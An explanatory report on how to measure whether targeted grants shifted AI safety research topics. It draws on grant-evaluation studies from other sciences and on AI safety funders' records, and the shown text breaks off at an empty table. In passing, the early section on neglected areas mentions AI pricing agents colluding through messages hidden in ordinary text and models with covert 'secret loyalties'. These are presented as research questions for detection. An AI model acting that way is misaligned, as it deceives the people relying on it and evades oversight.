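# Measuring whether targeted funding shifted the distribution of AI safety research

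## What counts as a shift in research, and how a grant could cause one

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, but definitions of its scope vary. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines it narrowly as technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. Other people also include work in law, economics and political science. Most of the technical work concerns one AI system at a time: how to train it to act as people intend, how to understand its internal workings (interpretability), and how to test it for dangerous abilities.

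Philanthropic foundations, governments and companies fund AI safety research in two ways. Response-mode funding goes to projects on topics the researchers chose, while targeted funding goes to a topic the funder chose, usually through a published call for proposals. Since 2024, several funders have issued targeted calls for areas they consider neglected, including multi-agent safety, structural risk and the concentration of power. Counting papers alone cannot show whether that money caused researchers to change what they work on.

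### Three areas that funders call neglected

Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise from interactions among AI systems, often run by different parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination (agents share a goal but fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market). Making each agent do what its owner wants does not remove the problem, because agents whose owners have opposed interests can still end up in a damaging conflict. One research question is how a regulator could detect collusion between two companies' pricing agents if the agents coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text.

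There is some evidence that multi-agent safety has been neglected. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put 31 under improving human feedback and none under multi-agent safety. The zero is partly due to the sorting method, which put each paper only in its best-fitting category, so a paper with a multi-agent component could have been counted elsewhere. The count also excludes work the companies did not publish.

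Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explained it with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and on one reading of the history this widened the war even though the trains ran as intended. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. One structural research question is whether AI that tracks missile submarines would make those forces so vulnerable that even a defensive state would feel pressure to escalate first. Answering it takes political scientists and historians as well as engineers.

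Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, lists secret loyalties among the ways this could happen. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly favors one person or faction while governments and businesses rely on it. Researchers could study which tests or training records would let an outside auditor find such a loyalty.

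The areas overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include monopolistic markets among the structural effects of AI, while Hammond and colleagues treat collusion in markets as a multi-agent failure. A paper on AI agents that fix prices for a dominant firm could go under either heading, and arguably under power concentration too. Anyone who counts papers therefore needs to settle on a codebook (written rules for assigning a grant, paper or person to a category) before starting.

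### From a call to a published paper

A call affects research only through a series of decisions. Researchers read the call and some write proposals. The funder picks winners, the winners hire, their teams publish, and other researchers may then take up the topic. Evidence of these steps appears in different places and at very different times. The delays below are rough estimates for a call with ordinary academic timing.

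| Step | Where it leaves a trace | Delay after the call opens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The funder's own files, which outsiders rarely see | 1 to 3 months |
| Awards | Grant databases and announcements | 3 to 9 months |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, staff pages, headcounts | 6 to 15 months |
| Papers | Preprint servers, then workshop and conference proceedings | 1 to 3 years |
| Later work by others | Citations and new papers, usually with no mention of the grant | 2 years or more |

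Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call by five funders, closed on 8 August 2026. The funders planned to decide in the autumn, and projects last one to two years. The money may pay for postdocs and PhD students, whom the winners still have to recruit. Most of the resulting papers should appear in 2027 and 2028, so a count of papers at the end of 2026 can capture almost none of the awards' effect.

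A researcher who spends a month on a proposal for multi-agent research has read the literature, found collaborators and drafted a plan, and may carry on with the topic even if the proposal is rejected. The application effect is the change of topic among everyone who applies, funded or not. The funding effect is the further change among those who receive the money. An evaluator who compares only winners with losers measures the funding effect but misses the application effect, because both groups applied.

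The link between an award and a paper is easier to trace than most of the chain, since authors usually thank their funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, searched the first pages and acknowledgments of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organizations and funders, and confirmed a connection for about 600. It estimates that the search missed around 10% of organizational affiliations. But an acknowledgment shows only that the authors had the money, and they might have written the same paper without it.

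### Growth, share and cause

"Funding shifted the field" can mean that the number of papers, people or dollars in the targeted area grew, that the area's share of the AI safety total grew, or that the funding caused the growth. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and the first can be true while the other two are false.

For safety research as a whole, the conference data show a much larger rise in the count of papers than in their share. Accepted safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, a 111-fold increase, even though the 2026 data omit that year's third conference. Accepted papers of all kinds more than quadrupled over the same period, so safety's share rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. That is still a very large shift, but less than a quarter of the increase in the count.

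A share also depends on what goes into the total. The conference count found 2,328 safety papers over eight years. *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a much wider definition and includes 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024. Those make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Shares computed from these two totals are not comparable, and changing the definition partway through a series can shift the share even if the research stays the same.

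An invented example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose safety researchers publish 400 papers in the year before a call, 20 of them on multi-agent safety. Three years later they publish 900, 63 of them on multi-agent safety. The count has slightly more than tripled, while the share has risen from 5% to 7%, a factor of 1.4. Had the share stayed at 5%, there would have been 45 multi-agent papers, so 25 of the 43 additional papers are due to the growth of safety research and 18 to the higher share.

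Those 18 papers are the most that anyone could credit to the grants on this evidence, and even they may have another source. Suppose that the multi-agent share of all AI research, most of which the safety funders never touched, also rose by a factor of 1.4 over the same three years. The calculation is then:

papers left to explain = papers observed − (new total × old share × growth of the topic's share elsewhere)

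= 63 − (900 × 0.05 × 1.4) = 63 − 63 = 0

That leaves no papers to credit to the safety grants. If the share elsewhere had risen by a factor of only 1.2, the expected number would be 54, leaving 9 papers that could be credited to the grants. Those 9 would still be weak evidence of an effect, because with a base of only 20 papers, year-to-year chance could move the expected number by a dozen in either direction.

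This is a simple form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group exposed to a call with the change in a similar group that was not. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, either in proportion or in percentage points. If the multi-agent share of all AI research went from 2% to 2.8%, it rose by the same proportion as the share of safety research, which would leave no rise to attribute to the grants. In percentage points, it rose by 0.8 while the safety share rose by 2, which would leave 1.2 points, or about 11 papers, for the grants. Proportions seem the better choice when a topic spreads from a small base, but an evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results.

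The grants could have had an effect even if the remainder is zero. Without them, safety researchers might have been slower than everyone else to take up the topic.

### What else can produce a rise

Whether a grant caused a shift depends on the counterfactual, which is what researchers would have worked on had the call not existed. If a student wins a grant to study collusion among AI agents, and the supervisor would otherwise have paid for the same project from a general budget, then the grant changed the student's source of income but not the topic. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group that the intervention did not reach. The UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book* (2026), warns against mixing between this group and the group that the intervention did reach. Mixing is hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety,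 because people who ignored a call go to the same workshops as people who answered it.

A background trend is growth in an area that would have happened without the targeted money. As companies deploy more AI agents, for example, researchers with no safety grant start to study how agents interact. AI research in general is growing quickly. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions in the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint server for the field, grew by 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, against 8% for papers outside computer science. The evidence for agents in particular is weaker. The blog post *AI Research Is Eating Itself* (2026) describes a topic model of 106,000 AI papers in which the agent topic grew 1.78-fold between January 2025 and March 2026. That topic mixes multi-agent systems with tool use and automated workflows, so the figure is at best a hint, but a background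 rise of that size would more than account for the rise in the invented example.

Safety research has grown mostly without visible help from its usual funders. In the conference count, 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 had backing from a tracked safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

The preprint record has also just become harder to use, because on 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month. The decisions on the joint multi-agent call came in the same season, so anyone comparing preprints from before and after those awards will also be comparing two sets of submission rules.

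Relabeling means describing planned or existing work in a funder's terms without changing its content. An economist who has studied pricing algorithms for ten years might retitle the next paper as a study of "AI collusion" and submit it to a funding call on multi-agent AI. The count of papers in that area would rise by one even though the research hadn't changed. The risk is greatest where a call covers topics people already study, and Longview Philanthropy acknowledges that most of its priority areas already have active research communities.

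Displacement is growth in one area of safety research that comes from people or money leaving another. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on assessing spending proposals, gives the example of a business that receives a government loan and hires workers whom other, perhaps more productive, firms might have employed. In AI safety, a group that wins a multi-agent grant might move two of its interpretability researchers onto the project. The grant would then cause new multi-agent papers, but it would also prevent the interpretability papers those two people would have written.

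### New entrants and redirected researchers

Whether displacement counts as a failure depends on what the funder wanted. A funder who thinks the field has too few people wants new entrants, such as the social scientists and historians whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe hoped to bring in. New entrants add to the total and bring knowledge that the field lacks, but they may need a year or more to learn the subject. A funder who thinks the field has enough people but they are working on the wrong things wants to redirect researchers who already know the subject. These researchers can start sooner, but their old topics lose researchers. Redirection may also be expensive, since Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that moving scientists even to marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money. Alongside project grants, Longview Philanthropy's call offers a career track for both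 people developing skills in the area and people moving their existing skills into it.

It is hard to tell these two successes apart using counts and shares. In the earlier example, 20 of 400 safety papers were on multi-agent safety. If a grant produces 10 more and newcomers write them, the result is 30 of 410, or 7.3%. If safety researchers write them in place of 10 papers on other topics, it is 30 of 400, or 7.5%. The count is the same in both cases, and the share is slightly higher in the second, where the total number of safety papers didn't grow. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to look up what each author was publishing before the call.

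## What targeted grants did to research topics in other sciences

Funders in medicine, energy and engineering were issuing targeted calls long before anyone did so for AI safety, and researchers have since checked the publication records of the scientists involved to see who changed topic. Scientists who answer a call tend to work close to its topic already, and they move closer after applying. It is much less clear whether the money causes this shift, and some of the shift fades once a grant ends.

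### What it costs to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, awards most of its project grants through open (response-mode) competitions. Its targeted calls, known as "requests for applications", have their own funding and review panels. Staff told Myers that they use these requests to support areas of science where NIH has no active grants. The director of one NIH institute said their purpose was to open up relatively neglected fields.

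Myers treated every pairing of a scientist with a request as a decision to apply or not, and compared scientists who applied to a request with those who could have but didn't. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairs, and the average chance of an application was about 1 in 1,800. Because each scientist appears in many pairs, the model can also account for some scientists applying for more grants than others.

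To measure how far a request lay from a scientist's past papers, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed for finding related articles. It scores two texts by the topics they share:

similarity of texts A and B = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in A × weight of the topic in B)

A topic's weight rises with how often it appears in the text and falls with how common it is across the literature. Two papers that both discuss the Zika virus at length therefore score much higher than two that both mention DNA.

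The model then relates the chance of applying mainly to similarity, the money set aside, and the number of rivals a scientist would expect. Rivals matter because more money attracts more of them. To estimate their number, Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and its similarity to the scientist's work, then added up the predictions for everyone else.

Similarity affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. In one version of the model, one standard deviation more similarity (a typical-sized difference between pairs) raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. When Myers left expected rivals out of the model, the figure for money fell to 2.4, because it then combined the appeal of more money with the deterrent of more competitors. Most of the response came from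 scientists whose work was already very close to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the article, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In the published version, these estimates imply that it takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it) to make up for one standard deviation of lost similarity. That is a small change of topic, roughly the difference, for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The abstract of a 2018 draft by Myers also put the amount at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure.

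NIH paid more for targeted work, but far less than four times as much. First-year awards under its requests were about 9% larger than comparable open awards, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. In a sample of about 34,000 applications, 47% of the targeted ones succeeded, compared with 50% of the open ones. These terms are unlikely to have drawn many scientists from distant research topics. They also drew relatively few beginners, with "new investigators" submitting 20% of the targeted applications and 26% of the open ones.

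The requests may still be worth the money. Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and concluded that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. A funder that wants more good work on a topic can be content with applicants who already work on it, but they are more of a concern if the funder wants to change what people work on.

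### Applying and winning

To learn what happens after people apply, an evaluator needs to know whom the funder rejected. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research provided this information, and Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, used it to compare winners, rejected applicants, and scientists in the same fields who had not applied. The working-paper version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), describes the data as covering 21 calls between 2011 and 2018. Mancuso and Broström measured how similar the topics of each scientist's published papers were to those in the text of the call, both before and after the call.

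The comparison needs two steps, the first of which is matching. People who apply for a grant on, say, new materials differ from the average scientist in ways that would affect their later work anyway, so the researcher looks for non-applicants who resembled the applicants before the call. Mancuso and Broström used optimal full matching separately for each call. This method sorts everyone into small sets, each with at least one applicant and one non-applicant, so that the total difference within the sets is as small as possible.

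The second step is difference-in-differences, this time applied to people rather than to whole fields. Suppose similarity to the call runs from 0 to 100 and the average scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Before the call | After the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Rejected applicants | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Matched non-applicants | 30 | 34 | +4 |

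The non-applicants' 4 points are the background trend, since the whole field drifted a little toward the topic. Subtracting them gives the application effect:

application effect = change among applicants − change among matched non-applicants = 12 − 4 = 8

funding effect = change among winners − change among rejected applicants = 12 − 12 = 0

Applicants shifted their research toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference in this shift between winners and rejected applicants. Differences in how much people published after the call could not explain the pattern. In the working-paper version, winners' lack of any extra shift was most striking for men and for junior researchers.

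Mancuso and Broström had expected both effects. They expected winners to move further because a winner has a contract with the funder and the money to carry out the project. They expected an application effect because a rejected team can look for another funder or do a cheaper version of the project. They discuss some precedent for an application effect, a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss program for interdisciplinary research. Those applicants went on to publish more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied, whether or not they won.

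If the application effect is real, a call for proposals may mostly influence applicants who don't receive funding. With 100 applicants and 10 awards, an evaluator who follows only the winners would miss the change in direction among the other 90.

But selection could produce the same numbers. Suppose some materials scientists decide in January to start working on batteries, and apply to a call on batteries in June because they already have that plan. Over the next few years all of them, including those rejected, publish more on batteries, while the matched non-applicants, who had no such plan, carry on as before. The calculation again gives an application effect of 8, though nobody changed topic because of the call. Matching on past publications doesn't solve this, because in June the plan hasn't yet led to a paper.

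Selection could also hide a real funding effect. Reviewers tend to favor applicants with a record in the topic, who have less room to move toward it. If the winners would have moved 6 points without any money and the rejected applicants 12, and the grant adds 6 points for the winners, both groups move 12 points. The difference is then zero even though the money doubled the winners' movement. It could also be zero if many rejected applicants found money for their projects elsewhere. The foundation's choice of winners would then have made little difference to anyone's topic, but that would not show that the projects needed no money.

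Mancuso and Broström acknowledge the problem and do not claim to have fully separated selection from the effect of the grants. The absence of a significant difference also does not rule out a modest funding effect. But the rejected applicants' later papers were also closer to the call, so finding this among the winners is not enough to show that the grants moved them.

### A program that looked for newcomers

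Grants in energy research look more effective, at least at first sight. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) studied scientists with grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's general funder of basic science. They compared the text of publications by these scientists and by matched controls with the topic of the grant. After the award, the funded scientists' work moved closer to the grant topic than the controls' work did.

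This does not contradict the Swedish result. In the invented table above, comparing winners with matched non-applicants gives a difference of 12 − 4 = 8 points, and an evaluator with no data on rejected applicants would credit all 8 to the grant. Comparing winners with rejected applicants gives a difference of zero. A comparison with non-applicants can't show whether winners changed topics because of the money, the work on the proposal, or a plan they already had.

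Popp and colleagues found the largest movement into clean energy under the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), and less under general calls from the NSF's traditional directorates. Lowry's *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* describes ARPA-E as a part of the Department of Energy that funds high-risk, high-payoff work on advanced energy technologies. ARPA-E also explicitly tries to bring in scientists from other areas, and Popp and colleagues take their result as a sign that such efforts can succeed.

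Some of this gap probably follows from how movement was measured. Scientists who answer a general call propose their own topics, usually close to their recent papers, so they have little distance to move. A newcomer to clean energy starts much farther from the grant topic. Still, a program that wants newcomers has to find people willing to change topics that much, and ARPA-E evidently found some.

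That can be consistent with Myers's estimate of how much it costs to move a scientist. The fourfold figure describes a typical member of a very large population, but a program with a limited number of awards needs only a few people who would move for unusually little money or who find the move unusually attractive, such as a chemist who has wanted to work on batteries for years. The wording of the call and the staff who promote it may help to find those people, for much less money than it would take to persuade the average scientist.

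*Off the beaten path*, a study of when academics enter fields that are new to them, found no relation between research funding and entering a new field. Among academics who did enter one, those with a grant tended to move further from their previous work, though the paper describes this result as tentative. This evidence suggests that grants do less to prompt a move than to extend one the researcher has already decided to make.

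Similarity to a grant topic measures only the gain in the new area, so it also doesn't show how much work the shift displaced in the old ones. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for Popp and Acuna's project, raised the possibility of such displacement.

### What happens when the grant ends

A funder might accept paying a lot to move researchers to a new topic if they stayed there. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, studied 10,475 recipients of British grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. They used matching to pair recipients of thematic (targeted) grants with similar recipients of response-mode grants.

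The measure of topic relies on citations instead of words. An algorithm groups papers that are closely linked by citations into clusters, and each cluster counts as a topic. A researcher's work in a given period is then described as a distribution, such as 70% of papers in one cluster and 30% in another. Comparing the distributions from before, during and after the grant shows how far the person moved and whether they came back. An advantage is that researchers can't change cluster just by adopting a funder's vocabulary, although they might if they also start citing the funder's favorite papers.

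Recipients of thematic grants changed their focus more than comparable recipients of response-mode grants. When the funding ended, both groups tended to return toward their original interests. Madsen and Nielsen also found no evidence that thematic funding made recipients' portfolios more diverse, which might have happened if recipients had kept the new topic alongside their old ones.

The NIH data show a similar pattern. Mancuso and Broström summarize Myers as finding that scientists who won targeted NIH grants at first published papers very similar to the aims of the call, but that the similarity declined again after a few years.

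The response-mode grantees in Britain also drifted back to their earlier topics, so reversion seems to be a general feature of project grants, not just targeted ones. A project is usually a temporary departure from a researcher's main line of work. An evaluator's result therefore depends on when they count papers. If a grant runs for three years and papers appear a year or two after the work, a count in the fourth year will measure the grantees' output near the peak of their shift in topic. A count in the eighth year could give a much lower figure for the same people.

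Even if grantees return to their old topics, the field as a whole may not. A professor who wins a grant on a new topic might hire two doctoral students, return to the old topic after four years, and leave behind two young researchers who know only the new one. The professor's publication record would show a temporary change, even though the number of people working on the new topic had risen permanently.

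### What the Norwegian and Swiss study found

The broadest comparison found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt shifts in topic than response-mode grants did. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a London-based group that studies how research works, examined targeted programs of the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. RoRI's summary, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, describes how the team tracked grant leaders' publications before, during and after a targeted award and compared them with the publications of people with response-mode grants. Topics changed gradually and by similar amounts under both kinds of funding.

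*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and other members of the team, explains the method, though for a data set that also included a Danish funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The researchers assigned each paper to a topic using clusters in a very large citation network, then estimated how likely a grant leader was to publish on each topic before and after the award. They used the change under non-targeted grants as the baseline.

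Percentages based on only a few papers can be misleading. A researcher with no papers out of three on a topic before the grant and one out of three afterwards would seem to have jumped from 0% to 33%. Brady and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method that pulls estimates based on very few papers toward more moderate values. This prevents chance from creating large shifts, but it can also make a real shift harder to see when a researcher publishes little.

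Their early results suggested that what researchers publish aligns closely with what targeted programs fund. This fits well with RoRI's later finding and need not mean that the programs steered research. If targeted grants go mostly to people who already publish on the topic, as Myers's results suggest they would, the alignment will be close and the shift in topics small.

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, went further than the study when it reported that targeted calls "don't shift what scientists study in the longer-term". RoRI compared targeted grants only with another kind of grant, so both kinds may shift what people study by about the same amount. RoRI also says that the findings do not suggest targeted funding is ineffective. For instance, the study covered only publications, so it could not detect patents, contracts or work with public bodies, which some of the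 programs may have wanted more than papers.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement goes away once one looks at whom each study used for comparison and what it measured.

| Study | Comparison group | Measure of topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Potential applicants who did not apply | Similarity of the call to past papers | About four times the expected funding to offset one standard deviation of similarity |
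| Popp and colleagues | Matched controls | Similarity of papers to the grant topic | Funded scientists moved closer, most of all under ARPA-E |
| Mancuso and Broström | Matched non-applicants and rejected applicants | Similarity of papers to the call | Applicants moved more than non-applicants; winners moved no more than rejected applicants |
| Madsen and Nielsen | Matched response-mode grantees | Change from the researcher's own earlier topics | Thematic grantees changed more; both groups tended to return |
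| RoRI | Response-mode grantees | Change in topics over the whole publication record | No clear evidence of a larger or more abrupt shift |

Comparing recipients of targeted grants with people who have no grant measures the effect of receiving money for a topic, while comparing them with people who hold response-mode grants measures the effect of the funder choosing the topic. The second effect should usually be smaller, because any grant lets a researcher hire people and try something new. The second comparison is also more useful to a funder that will spend its money on research either way, since that funder is choosing between a targeted call and an open one.

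The British, Norwegian and Swiss studies measured how far researchers moved from their own earlier work, not whether they moved toward the funder's topic. Suppose two biologists each shift a third of their papers to new topics, one with a targeted grant on antibiotic resistance and the other with an open grant. By this measure, the targeted grant appears to have had no special effect, even though the first biologist moved to the topic the funder wanted and the second might have moved to any topic. Studies that measure similarity to the call can detect this difference. RoRI's finding that targeted and open grants led to shifts of similar size is therefore compatible with some successful steering.

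Of the two studies with response-mode comparison groups, Madsen and Nielsen found a larger change under thematic grants and RoRI did not. Program design may explain the difference. RoRI points out that funders use the label "targeted" for programs with very different aims and rules, and an average over many of them could hide a few that shift researchers' topics a lot. Some calls are also so broad that many researchers can apply without changing topic. For example, Myers notes that when the US Congress wanted research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, NIH asked for a Zika vaccine as part of a wider call on countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. A scientist who already worked on resistant bacteria could have answered that call.

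The measured effect of a grant also depends heavily on whether a study looks at single papers or at researchers' whole records. RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the grant leaders' wider output changed much less. Suppose 2 of the 20 papers a professor published before a grant were on the funder's topic. During the grant, the professor publishes another 20, and the 4 that acknowledge the grant are all on that topic. If those 4 replace the 2 the professor would have written without the grant, the topic's share of the professor's work rises from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads only the grant papers sees a share of 100% and may credit the grant with 4 extra papers on the topic when it added 2.

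Researchers' full publication records are a better guide than their grant-funded papers to whether they have changed what they work on. The grant-funded papers show whether the funder got the work it paid for, which is worth knowing but much easier to achieve than a change in research direction.

### What carries over to a young field

The five studies cover established sciences with large public funders, which AI safety resembles only in part. Myers's fourfold figure is the least likely to apply to AI safety. Biomedical scientists often depend on equipment, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000, so changing topics may mean refitting a laboratory. A machine-learning researcher who moves from interpretability to multi-agent safety can keep most of the same tools. Expertise and research taste are harder to replace. A historian who takes up structural risk has a good deal to learn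 about AI, and would probably need as much persuading to switch as a virologist would. The broader finding, that closeness to past work matters more than the amount of funding, seems likely to hold in AI safety as well.

Rejected applicants have more options when a field has more funders. A Swedish scientist whom one foundation turned down could try others. In AI safety, a handful of funders support much of the specialized work, and five of them issued the 2026 multi-agent call together, so one rejection may rule out several funders at once. That should weaken the application effect and strengthen the funding effect. But most safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences have no visible backing from the field's usual funders, which suggests that many rejected applicants could continue on a university salary or a company's budget. Which of these matters more probably depends on the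 topic, because a theorist can continue without a grant more easily than a team that needs to run thousands of AI agents.

Having few funders also makes response-mode grants a worse baseline. When researchers can choose among many agencies, their proposals to open competitions partly reflect what they want to study. But if the same few foundations run both the targeted and the open calls, applicants to the open calls will have read the targeted ones and know what the foundations like. Some of the steering then happens within the response-mode grants, so comparing them with targeted grants would understate the foundations' influence on research topics.

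Newcomers probably account for more of the change in topics in a young field. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, a presentation on energy research, Dugoua (2025) points out that economic models often assume a fixed supply of researchers, so a subsidy can only move people between topics. Dugoua instead tests whether Department of Energy funding produces new scientists, using doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020. Studies that follow established grant leaders don't capture this effect, because a student starting a first project has no earlier topic to leave. In AI safety, where a call may pay for doctoral students and postdocs, bringing in newcomers could be the main way funding changes the mix of research. This isn't certain to work, however. Dugoua also cites earlier research with Gerarden in which new inventors responded less than inventors already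 established in clean energy.

It is unclear whether AI safety researchers would return to earlier topics when their grants end. Someone who has published on AI safety for only two years has no long-standing specialty to return to, so a grant may set the direction of their career. But grants under the joint multi-agent call last only one or two years, while a large NIH grant usually lasts several. Few funders support some topics, and a researcher who can't find further money for one of them will have to work on something else.

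The background trend is a more serious obstacle. NIH staff often requested work on subjects that scientists had been neglecting, so a rise in research on those subjects would have been somewhat surprising without the money. Structural risk may be similarly neglected today, but multi-agent research probably is not, given the spread of AI agents. A rise in multi-agent research after a funding call is therefore weaker evidence that the call had an effect than the same rise in a neglected medical subject would have been.

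## What AI safety funders' grant records show

Funders announce most awards well before the resulting papers appear, so grant records are the earliest public sign of a change in direction. But the records are hard to interpret, and public figures for the largest AI safety funder's giving in all of 2024 range from $46 million to $168 million because each covers a different set of grants.

### From a list of awards to a distribution

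An entry in a grant database is usually short. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, lists the fund that paid, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. To turn such entries into a distribution, an evaluator collects the awards from every funder in scope, assigns each award to a year and a category, and adds up the dollars:

share of an area = dollars awarded in the area that year ÷ all AI safety dollars awarded that year

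*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, by Stephen McAleese, adds up AI safety grants from the databases of several large funders, including Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025); the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The total for 2024 was $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million and SFF $13.2 million.

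A total like that depends on many small decisions that other people could reasonably have made differently. McAleese counted only work on risks from advanced AI, which left out research on fairness, privacy and jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on pandemics, so McAleese estimated that about two thirds of its 2023 grants concerned AI safety. McAleese left out the FTX Future Fund's grants from August 2022 onward because the fund went bankrupt along with its parent company that November, and many recipients had to return their money.

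The overview breaks down the money by funder, not topic, so it shows that SFF supplied about 12% of the 2024 total but not how much of the $111.2 million went to multi-agent safety.

### Totals since 2024

The amounts are much larger now. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a wider category that also includes security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, gives a third figure for 2025, which is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds.

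| What the figure for Coefficient Giving covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million |
| AI safety grants in the public database, in McAleese's count | $63.6 million | none |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
| Public grants of two funds | none | $400 million |

Giving to technical research more than tripled, while the wider category roughly doubled. Comparing $63.6 million for 2024 with $400 million for 2025 gives a sixfold rise, but much of that is because the two figures come from different sources.

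Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in the wider category in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a data series ending in July would look very different from one ending in August.

Other funders are growing even faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. These are rough guesses, and the Longview figure is just the first half of the year doubled. If they are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding the bulletin covers will fall from about three quarters to a little over half. An evaluator who codes only Coefficient Giving's database will miss more funding each year, and may miss more in some topics than in others. For example, Macroscopic Ventures, which plans to give $100 million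 in 2026, lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its few priorities.

### Sorting the money by topic

SFF recommended grants worth $34.2 million to 89 organizations in 2025. An analyst looked briefly at each organization's website and assigned it to one or two cause areas, based on its work over the previous two years. The analyst then calculated a minimum and a maximum for each area. The minimum counts only grants to organizations that clearly work mainly in the area, while the maximum adds the whole grant of every organization that does some work there. For AI, the range was $28.2 million to $30.6 million, and the analyst used the midpoint, $29.4 million, or 86% of the total.

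That range is narrow because only about $2.5 million went to organizations with two cause areas. Within AI safety, many groups work on several topics, so the same method could give a range too wide to be useful. If $1 million goes to groups that study only multi-agent safety and $9 million to groups that also study other topics, the range is $1 million to $10 million. The midpoint of $5.5 million assumes that the mixed groups spend half of their $9 million on multi-agent safety, which nobody has checked.

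Another weakness of coding by organization is that grantees can change their focus. The analyst had noticed many earlier SFF grantees turning to AI in the previous year or two. If a group that used to study nuclear war now studies AI, the AI share of SFF's money rises even though SFF is supporting the same group.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorts Open Philanthropy's listed grants, excluding those for policy, into areas such as interpretability, robustness and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), mostly by the name of the grant. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the $28 million in technical grants listed for 2024 when the list was downloaded. The analysis projects that technical grants excluding that category would fall from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024.

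None of these three efforts reports funding for multi-agent safety, structural risk or power concentration separately. McAleese gives totals by funder, the SFF breakdown puts everything about AI in one category, and the Open Philanthropy analysis leaves out policy grants, which probably include much of the work on the last two areas. Someone would have to recode the individual awards to find each area's share.

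### Coding four awards

Classifying awards by research topic takes judgment, as the AI Safety Fund's grants show. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now manages it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. A sensible first rule is to code an award as multi-agent safety only if it studies a risk that arises from interactions among AI systems.

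| Grantee | Project | Code under the rule | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
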